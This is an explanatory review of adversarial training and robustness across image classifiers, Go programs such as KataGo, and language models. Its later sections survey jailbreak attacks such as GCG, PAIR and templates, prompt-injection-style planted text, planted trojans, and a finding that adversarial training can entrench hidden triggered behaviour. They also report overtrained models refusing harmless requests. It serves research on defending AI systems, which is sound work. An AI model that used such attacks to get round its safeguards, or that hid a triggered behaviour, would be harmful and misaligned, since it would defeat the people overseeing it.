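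On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the network's median confidence in fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retraining needed 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class has, and retraining without that imbalance did not help. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of generator into the "fooling" class, so it had learned the generator's style. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this style is easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. The gain may not extend to the two other methods they had used to fool the original network, which were evolving each pixel separately and following gradients.

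Their explanation is that a classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, so the region it assigns to a class can reach far beyond the training examples. A few thousand fooling images cover only a little of that space. If they are right, retraining left most of the errors in place, and the next search found some of them. The confidence scores can't confirm this because they don't show whether the later images would also have fooled the first network.

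### Why Go is a favourable test

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) give several reasons to expect Go programs to be robust. Go programs are far stronger than any human, while image classifiers struggle to surpass people. The attacker can only make legal moves, and the rules define the winner unambiguously. Because Go is a contest by nature, there should be no basic conflict between playing well in general and resisting a hostile opponent.

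All the experiments below concern KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, or programs built on it. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then explores possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits" per move. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and idealised versions of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

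### A patch and a second attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo, then progressed to stronger versions and deeper search.

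The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed too, ending the game, and under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for a large area because the adversary had stray stones there. Wang and colleagues responded with a hard-coded patch that prevents KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result. With this patch in place, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

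Repeating the attack against the patched program produced the cyclic attack. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the ring is captured. An amateur would see the threat and capture the small group inside the ring first. The adversary plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

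With 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, the patched program lost 95.7% of its games against the second attack, and the unpatched one lost 97.3%. The second attack therefore exploited a weakness that existed before the patch and that the patch didn't remove. More search helped only slowly, and the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

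Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

### Three defences and their attackers

KataGo's developer began adversarial training in December 2022. KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 search visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

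Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. They compare the computing power used to train the attacker with that used to train its target. A copy of KataGo would win half its games against KataGo with 100% of the target's training compute, so a high win rate with a small fraction of that compute points to a specific weakness. The table shows their main results. The attackers always used 600 visits per move.

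| Network attacked | Attack | Attacker's win rate (network's visits per move) | Attacker's compute as share of network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 97% (4,096), 72% (10 million) | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, "continuous" | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
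| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, "big" | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, "atari" | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, "stall" | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, trained further | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

Wang and colleagues had put the first share at 14%, using a lower estimate of what KataGo cost to train.

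The KataGo rows show that adversarial training worked against each known attack. In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift and "continuous" adversaries to the training data. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the continuous adversary's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the "big" adversary, which gets KataGo to build a larger, oblong ring. This adversary won more often than the attack it replaced.

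The second defence followed Christiano's recipe more closely. Tseng and colleagues started from the undefended 2022 network and, for nine rounds, alternated between retraining KataGo against the latest adversary and training that adversary further against the new KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. Given enough search, it soon won over 95% of games against that adversary. It also kept beating the earlier ones, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round.

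Tseng and colleagues used the ninth adversary only to test the final network. They report a 90% win rate for it but don't say how much the network searched. The "atari" and "stall" adversaries, trained without access to the intermediate networks, also found cyclic attacks, though these mostly failed once the network searched more. Retraining also made the network somewhat weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 network beat the final network in 66% of their games, although both are superhuman. Image classifiers show a similar trade-off between robustness and performance, but Tseng and colleagues had seen no fundamental reason for one in Go.

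The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals but had the same weakness. The original adversary, which had never been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Further training against the new program raised the adversary's win rate to 78%, even at 65,536 visits.

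The attack on the transformer took a lot of compute. The figure of 467% includes the adversary's earlier training against KataGo, but the additional training alone took 73% as much compute as training the transformer. The result still rules out convolution as the only cause of the vulnerability. On an 11 by 11 board, Tseng and colleagues built a position with a ring in which Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered the estimate to 1.7%, which was correct. Deeper search on the original position also corrected the estimate.

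### Was the gift attack a new weakness?

The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't involve a ring. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to capture one stone in return, but the move would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. One of the adversary's groups that seemed lost then survives. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

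The adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games but won none against the undefended 2022 network, even when that network searched only four visits per move. Taken at face value, this result means that adversarial training moved the vulnerability.

There are good reasons to doubt that adversarial training created this weakness. The adversary trained only against the December 2023 network, so it may be unable to exploit the same weakness in another network. KataGo's developer looked at older networks and found that they also misjudged the positions the gift adversary creates. He thought a highly specialised adversary was a more likely explanation than a new weakness. The 2022 and December 2023 networks also differ in design and by a year and a half of ordinary training, so even a new error need not have come from adversarial training. The evidence favours an old error that adversarial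 training left in place, but settling the question would require training a gift adversary against the 2022 network.

The cyclic attacks are easier to classify. The ninth adversary beat every earlier network in its series at 4,096 visits, and the "big" adversary also beat KataGo networks older than the one it trained against. If retraining had created the weaknesses that each new attack exploited, the new attacks should have failed against older networks. They succeeded, so they mostly exploited errors that retraining had missed rather than errors it had created.

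Adversarial training also removed some vulnerability to an attack the networks had never trained against. This attack, the "continuous" adversary, was developed separately against KataGo's official networks. Tseng and colleagues tested it on the networks from their own nine rounds. Resistance to it improved over the first four rounds and then levelled off, and it won only 5% of games against the final network. Part of the improvement may again be due to the adversary's inability to steer an unfamiliar opponent, which would also explain why the gains stopped.

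### What each new attack cost

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences made successful attacks harder to find. *Beyond the Board*, their summary of the project, reports that new attacks took more computing power than attacks on the undefended KataGo. The clearest evidence comes from games with deep search. The original adversary quickly began winning at high visit counts, while the "atari" and "stall" adversaries stopped improving with win rates of only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits.

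In other comparisons, the network with more adversarial training took less computation to attack. At 256 visits, the "atari" adversary passed a 60% win rate after about 500 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended network. In the official KataGo series, the "continuous" adversary needed 1,098 GPU-days of additional training, while the "big" adversary needed only 293 to do better against a network with more adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to a slow training schedule and bad luck in the earlier run, so a single run is weak evidence of how hard a network is to attack.

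The compute used in the nine rounds shows the same problem. The last column gives the deepest search the network used while the adversary trained against it.

| Round | Retraining the network (GPU-days) | Training the new adversary (GPU-days) | Deepest search faced (visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
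| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The networks from rounds 5 and 6 seemed robust at least partly because adversaries had got stuck refining a poor attack. The first adversary reached 1,024 visits in 238 GPU-days, while the fifth took 862 GPU-days and got no further than 32 visits. Someone who stopped after either round might have concluded that the process was converging, but the ninth adversary later beat these networks too, even when they used deep search. This apparent robustness resembles gradient masking, although these adversaries never had access to the network's gradients.

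The 26% figure for the attacker's share counts KataGo's original training and the training of the first eight adversaries as the defender's compute. The table shows that retraining the network nine times took only 282 GPU-days, while training the nine adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Defending against a known attack therefore takes much less compute than finding one, and a defender who wants to fix a weakness before someone exploits it has to search for attacks too.

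New attacks kept succeeding throughout these experiments, but nine rounds is a small number, and KataGo's own adversarial training used only a tiny share of its games. Tseng and colleagues think that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks. They suggest finding more efficient ways to generate attacks, training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy, and building programs that keep learning while someone is trying to exploit them.

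The similarity of the successful attacks is evidence against convergence. The adversaries varied the size of the ring, its place on the board and the shape of the group inside it. A person would see these as the same trick, and anyone who knows how to stop one version can almost certainly stop the others. The networks learned to handle each version they met without learning the general rule. This suggests that adding examples round by round is a slow way to remove even one weakness. The long run of successful attacks does not mean that KataGo has endless unrelated weaknesses, because the attacks all belong to one narrow family.

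The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger, stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them.

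## Language models, where no ball bounds the attack

KataGo's opponents can only make legal moves, but a language model accepts any text as a prompt. Adversarial training against jailbreaks means finding prompts that get past the model's refusals and training it to refuse them. This is harder with text than with images.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To change a token, an attacker has to replace it with a different one, whereas a pixel can be brightened slightly. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁸⁹ strings of 20 tokens. The gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement will help, so the attacker has to run the model on many candidates.

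The number of changed words is also a poor measure of change in meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word without changing the request. In any case, jailbreaks aren't confined to a ball, as Rando and colleagues noted, so the attacker may use any text.

Researchers also have to judge whether an attack worked, since a reply can be harmful, useless or something in between. They use human raters or another language model, and these judges' mistakes affect the reported success rates.

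No search can cover all possible text, so developers have to choose which attacks to train on. They have tried attacks written by people, attacks found by searching over tokens, and changes to the numbers inside the model.

### People looking for failures

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment with human attackers, which Paul Christiano proposed and the team carried out at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One language model continued short stories by a sentence, and a second model, the classifier, had to block every continuation in which a character got hurt. The team wanted to eliminate failures, meaning injuries that the classifier let through.

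The researchers trained a first classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts, then added adversarial examples in three rounds. Contractors wrote the first set by hand, and the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples to produce the second. For the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers trained each new classifier on the same total number of excerpts, so any improvement came from the kind of examples, not the number.

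Adversarial training roughly doubled the average time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The 44-minute figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. The contractors still found failures, and members of the research team, who searched in different ways, found failures that were more blatant than the contractors'. The doubling therefore measures resistance to the contractors' methods, not to other ways of searching.

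Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the examples that contractors had made against the others. The final classifier caught most of those made against earlier versions, so training had removed errors. Examples made against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, and Ziegler and colleagues concluded that most of its remaining failures were old. Adversarial training had mostly left these errors in place, as with the cyclic attacks in Go.

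Testing on ordinary stories could not have shown any of this, because the first and last classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious continuations in the sample. Both used a very strict threshold that also blocked about a quarter of harmless excerpts. That mattered little here, because the story generator could generate another continuation, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much less useful.

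### Training on points between words

Human attackers are slow, and automated searches over tokens take a lot of compute. R2D2, an adversarial training method by Mazeika and colleagues, generates adversarial examples with an attack called GCG, which appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and uses gradients to improve the string. Each example takes 2,565 forward passes through the model.

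A method that takes less compute attacks embeddings instead of tokens. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a language model first converts each token, and these numbers can change by any amount. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) let the attack move each embedding within a small L2 ball. For most of their models, the radius was between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. The attack takes ten gradient steps, much like PGD on an image, and the resulting points usually don't correspond to any real word.

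Their first method, CAT, trains the model on harmful requests x. For each one, it uses a refusal y and a harmful reply ŷ, and the attack chooses the change δ that makes ŷ most likely. The training objective is

minimise over θ: E [ log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y | x + δ) ] − E [ log p(y′ | x′) ]

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a reply, and x′ and y′ are an ordinary request and a good answer to it. The first part makes the harmful reply less likely and the refusal more likely under attack. The last term keeps the model useful, since the model could otherwise do well by refusing everything.

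A second method, CAPO, replaces the ordinary requests with a comparison to the original model. It trains the model to move towards refusal, relative to the original, by a fixed margin of 1/(2β). CAPO penalises overshooting the margin as much as falling short by the same amount, which discourages the model from drifting too far. A smaller β sets a larger margin, and in tests it made the model more robust but less useful.

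Training with R2D2 took at least 299 times as much computation as either method. Both methods also protected against attacks made of real text. Xhonneux and colleagues tested GCG, AutoDAN (which evolves jailbreak prompts) and PAIR (in which another language model rewrites the prompt). On the model Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded on 10% of harmful requests after CAT and on 40% after R2D2. Training the model Gemma in the same way but without the embedding attacks did not make it more robust, so the attacks were necessary.

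This protection extends beyond the region used in training. The ball keeps the number of tokens fixed, whereas GCG adds tokens and PAIR can rewrite the whole request. Similarly, the CIFAR-10 networks trained on L2 changes gained some resistance to L∞ attacks.

The tests are small, however. Phi-3-mini resisted every attack after CAPO, but the test used only 40 requests. A model that fails on 7% of such requests would still pass all 40 about one time in twenty. The main tests also didn't use attacks designed for the defence. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences with failure rates near zero in their original evaluations.

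### Refusing the wrong thing

Adversarial training can also create errors in ordinary use. The harmful requests in common training sets are mostly commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained models often refused requests phrased as commands but answered the same requests when phrased politely. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to "Could you please tell me a story?". It treated harmful requests the same way.

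The model had partly learned to refuse a grammatical form instead of a kind of content. Training caused it to wrongly refuse to tell a story. It probably already answered harmful requests that were phrased politely, and training left that error in place because nothing in the training data required the model to refuse them.

Standard tests can miss the new error of refusing harmless requests. Many tests of knowledge and reasoning leave out the formatting that marks a conversation, while safety tests include it, so a model can seem both useful and safe even if it is never both under the same conditions. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones and counted refusals. The CAT and CAPO models refused far fewer of these requests than the R2D2 model.

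### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

CAT and CAPO minimise an average loss, so a few requests on which the model fails badly can have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose WARDEN, which gives those requests more weight. It keeps the same attacks but replaces the average loss L over the training requests with an expression whose main part is

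t × log E [ exp(L / t) ]

Each request then influences training in proportion to exp(L / t). If two requests have losses of 1 and 3, they get 45% and 55% of the weight when t is 10, which is close to a plain average, and 12% and 88% when t is 1. WARDEN adjusts t during training and limits how far the weights can move from equal.

The next table gives the average success rate of four kinds of attack (direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG) on 40 harmful requests. WARDEN has two variants, and the table shows the one with the lower rate.

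| Model | No adversarial training | CAT | CAT with WARDEN | CAPO | CAPO with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 22.6% | 12.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.0% | 10.0% | 5.6% | 44.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 11.3% | 10.6% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |

Training on embeddings removed most of the errors that these text attacks find in Zephyr and Mistral, which had little protection to begin with. The results are less clear for the two Llama models, whose developer had already made them hard to attack. On Llama-3, CAT raised GCG's success rate from 10% (four requests in 40) to 22.5% (nine). CAT could have moved a vulnerability, but another copy of Llama-3 trained with CAT failed on only one request in 40, so the difference may come from chance in training.

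The lowest attack success rates sometimes came from models refusing too many harmless requests. Llama-3 resisted every attack after CAT with WARDEN but answered only 65% of the harmless requests, compared with 100% before. Zephyr answered 47.5% of them after CAPO with WARDEN. Other combinations had only small side effects. After CAT with WARDEN, Zephyr answered every harmless request, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59.1% to 56.7%.

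Researchers have begun to explain why protection carries over from embeddings to text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the embedding is linear, as is attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens. The model learns a task from examples in its prompt, and the attacker perturbs the embeddings of those examples. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues say the analysis helps explain why this training works against real prompts. They also cite an earlier finding by Fu, Ding and Wang that training on short adversarial strings can protect against strings whose length grows with the square of the training length. But they warn that reweighting known examples doesn't guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

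### Attacks on hidden activations

Embeddings are only the first set of numbers a network computes. Each later layer produces activations, which represent increasingly abstract properties of the input. Latent adversarial training attacks these activations directly. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into an early part f and a later part g, and train it to

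minimise over θ: sum over examples of [ maximum over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same formula with x + δ inside f. Moving δ to the activations lets the attack switch on the internal processes behind a failure without finding an input that triggers them. Casper and colleagues expected this to help against failures developers had not thought to look for. However, some patterns of activations don't correspond to any possible input, so some of the training effort may go into errors no attacker could cause.

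Their test of the method makes it clear which errors were old. They first gave each model "trojans", which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Then they trained the model further on clean data with one of the methods and checked whether the trojans had weakened. They also used attacks that were not used in training.

On ImageNet, latent training improved the best achievable combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness more than ordinary adversarial training did. The improvement was 68% larger both against 18 held-out attacks and against trojans triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% larger against trojans triggered by natural features of an image.

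Ordinary adversarial training made the ImageNet network less robust to the held-out attacks at most of the points Casper and colleagues measured. This is one of the more direct signs that vulnerability can move, but adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, which could account for part of the decline. Some of their training runs improved robustness to the same attacks, as an earlier study also found.

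Latent training had a much smaller advantage in language models. On the injury data from Ziegler and colleagues, the advantage was about 1% for both human-written adversarial examples and trojans. On Llama-2-7B, latent training removed trojans better than embedding training did with one dataset and worse with another. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. They found latent training harder to tune, because results depended on which layer they attacked and the size of the perturbation has no obvious meaning.

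In some runs on Llama-2, each of these methods strengthened the trojans, even though the training data contained no triggers. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had likewise found that adversarial training can entrench a planted behaviour, so that it stays hidden until its trigger appears.

### Larger models and the price of an attack

Christiano's guess about bigger networks has some support in language models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that larger models need fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness, although their training takes more computation because each example requires more. Their robustness also often transfers better to a new kind of attack. But without safety training, increasing a model's size did not reliably make it more robust.

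The same study found that attacks succeeded more often as the attacker used more computation, with or without adversarial training. When the defender doubled the computation for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation to keep the same success rate. On a log-log plot of attack computation against defence computation, the slope is therefore below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, four times as much computation for defence would require only twice as much for attack.

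This advantage for the attacker shrank as models grew. If the trend continues, very large models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. In the Go experiments, finding attacks already took far more computation than retraining against them. But that comparison concerned known attacks, while the slope measures how much protection each further unit of defence adds.

Comparing attacks by a fixed number of attempts hides differences in computation, because one attempt with GCG can require far more than one with a prewritten template. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measured the computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the computation in trillions of arithmetic operations.

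| Model size | GCG: cost of 50% success | GCG: success after 10 steps | Templates: cost of 50% success | Templates: success after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The compute needed rose twentyfold for GCG and less than threefold for templates. Most of GCG's rise comes from model size rather than greater robustness. The largest model is about fifteen times the size of the smallest, and GCG runs the model many times at each step, so each step takes about fifteen times as much compute. The fall from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model resists GCG. The larger model is hardly more difficult to attack with templates.

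Later training can also undo protection. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested the model Tulu 3 after successive stages of training. Templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the model was trained on example conversations, 67% after training on people's preferences between answers, and 90% after a final stage that rewarded answers a program can check. The later stages were not meant to weaken refusals. As in the CIFAR-10 networks that lost their resistance to old attacks, errors returned when training focused on something else.

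### Better against one attack, worse against another

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. Within ten steps, the success rate fell from 98% to 75% for PAIR and from 86% to 83% for templates, but rose from 36% to 67% for GCG.

By the before-and-after test, the safety training seems to have removed some errors and created others. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that GCG's strings look nothing like the prompts used in training. That would explain why the training did not help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable to it. GCG also ran for only ten steps, so it may have failed on the original model because it needed longer. In that case, the training made existing errors easier to find. The effects of the extra training also varied by subject, and for requests about cybercrime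 and other illegal activities, templates became more effective per unit of computation.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that a model will process. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies how a simpler form of planted text affects models that score text. These include rerankers, which sort search results, and reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during its training. The experiments do not test whether a chatbot would obey planted instructions, but success is easy to define because an irrelevant passage should not outrank a relevant one, and adding an unrelated sentence should not raise a passage's score.

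Tamber and colleagues trained models on one kind of attack at a time and tested them on the others. The next table shows their results for the reranker. The middle columns give the average number of editing steps an attack needed to push an irrelevant passage to the top, with failed attacks counted as 512 steps. The last column gives the share of planted sentences that raised a passage's score.

| Attack used in training | Steps with spelling and word-order edits | Steps with gradient-guided word swaps | Success of planted sentences |
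|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 62 | 21.1% |
| Spelling and word-order edits | 270 | 106 | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided word swaps | 202 | 178 | 21.8% |
| Changes to embeddings | 168 | 76 | 20.1% |
| Planted text | 112 | 52 | 0.2% |
| All four | 273 | 151 | 0.3% |

Training the reranker on edits made it harder to attack with other edits but had almost no effect on its vulnerability to planted sentences. Training it on planted text nearly eliminated that vulnerability but made editing attacks slightly easier. These losses in robustness are small enough that they could be due to chance, and the reward model showed a different pattern, with training on planted text also helping against edits. Whether robustness to one attack carries over to another therefore depends on the model's purpose as well as on the two attacks.

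Training on all four kinds of attack gave the reranker most of the benefit of each, and its average search quality rose slightly, from 61.5 to 62.4. Image classifiers, by contrast, usually lose ordinary accuracy. But when attacks could take up to 512 steps, spelling and word-order edits still succeeded in 80.8% of cases, down from 94.2% before, so the main effect was to make attacks take more steps. Tamber and colleagues found that shorter searches make the models look much more robust than they are.

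Tamber and colleagues also tested their reward models in the situation that worried the FAR.AI writers, where training a main system amounts to searching for its helper's errors. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one with an ordinary reward model and one with a reward model trained on all four kinds of attack. Another language model then compared the two chatbots' answers. Under the weaker of two limits on how far a chatbot could drift from its original behaviour, it rated the second chatbot's answer higher in 46.3% of comparisons and the first's in 42.6%, and the rest were ties. The second chatbot also drifted less during training, as one would expect if it had found fewer errors to exploit.

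## Where the vulnerability comes from: useful features, flaws of one network, or crowded representations

In images, Go and text, adversarial training removed some errors but left many others. Whether more training could remove the rest depends on their cause, which may be fragile patterns that do predict the label, accidents of one network's training, or crowded internal representations.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

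Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued for the first of these causes. They define a feature as any function f that takes an image and returns a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

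It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has changed every image in the most damaging way that the threat model permits:

E [ minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A useful, non-robust feature agrees with the label on average, but an attack can make that average agreement negative. Suppose a feature that measures ears has an average agreement of 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by 0.1. The feature is robust because its agreement stays positive, at 0.7. A feature that measures a faint texture might have an average agreement of 0.3, which the attacker can lower by 0.5 to −0.2, so that it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features because both lower the loss on unaltered images.

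To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and change it slightly so that this network calls it a frog.
3. Give the altered image the label "frog", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

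If the changes were meaningless noise, the new network would learn nothing about real frogs. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

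The random version has a possible loophole, since the attack might add faint traces of the new class that a robust network could also use. Ilyas and colleagues cite a test by Gabriel Goh, who found that such traces account for a small amount of accuracy. The fixed version closes the loophole by labeling every dog "frog", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs frogs. The new network was still right on 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned a good deal from patterns that people don't see.

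This account also explains transfer. Two networks trained on similar data will learn similar fragile patterns, so a change that reverses those patterns fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images and found that the designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by transferred examples.

A companion experiment has replicated less well. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features by altering images until an adversarially trained network responded to them as it did to the originals. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some robustness, which suggested that cleaning the data might be enough to make a network robust. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their network trained on the "robust" images kept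 only 2.0% accuracy under attack at ε = 8, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They concluded that the images still contained non-robust features. Their repetition of the relabelling experiment did agree with the original.

### Errors that belong to one network

PGD follows the gradient towards the wrong class, and that direction may contain useful patterns because the network has learned them. Altering a picture of a dog so that the network labels it a plane might make the picture bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) asked whether an attack could succeed without using such patterns.

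He trained a target network f on CIFAR-10 and ten more networks f₁, …, f₁₀ of the same design from different random starts. His attack looks for a small change that lowers

L(f, x, wrong label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, correct label)

The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the right answer. A pattern that all the networks use would raise the second term, so the search must find a pattern peculiar to the target. Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained network not used in the search. He also repeated the relabelling experiment with these examples, moving each class's label to the next class.

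| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a new network | Trained on the examples: accuracy with correct labels | Trained on the examples: accuracy with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples fool the target almost as reliably as PGD's, but hardly ever fool another network. A network trained on them learns nothing useful about the hidden patterns. Its 2.5% accuracy is below chance because it learned, as a person would from the same pictures, that things shaped like dogs have the label "frog". In the L∞ version of his experiment, even the network trained on PGD examples followed the visible shapes more often than the hidden patterns, which suggests that PGD examples contain a mixture.

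A commenter on the forum LessWrong once offered to bet on much the same outcome. The commenter expected to be able to fool a network with changes that leave a person's judgement as it was, and also the answer of a reference network trained on the same images. Nakkiran's attack does this with ten reference networks instead of one, and its changes rarely fool networks outside the ten either. This weakens Davis's argument from the examples that networks share. Those examples may well come from patterns in the data, but the same networks also have errors that they don't share.

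Nakkiran's other example shows how such errors can arise even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Every image is either all white (pixels of +1) or all black (pixels of −1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel. One label in ten is wrong. A simple linear rule separates the colours perfectly and resists any change below 0.9 per pixel, since every pixel in a white image is at least 0.9. Nakkiran trained a standard image network, ResNet18, on 10,000 such images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image.

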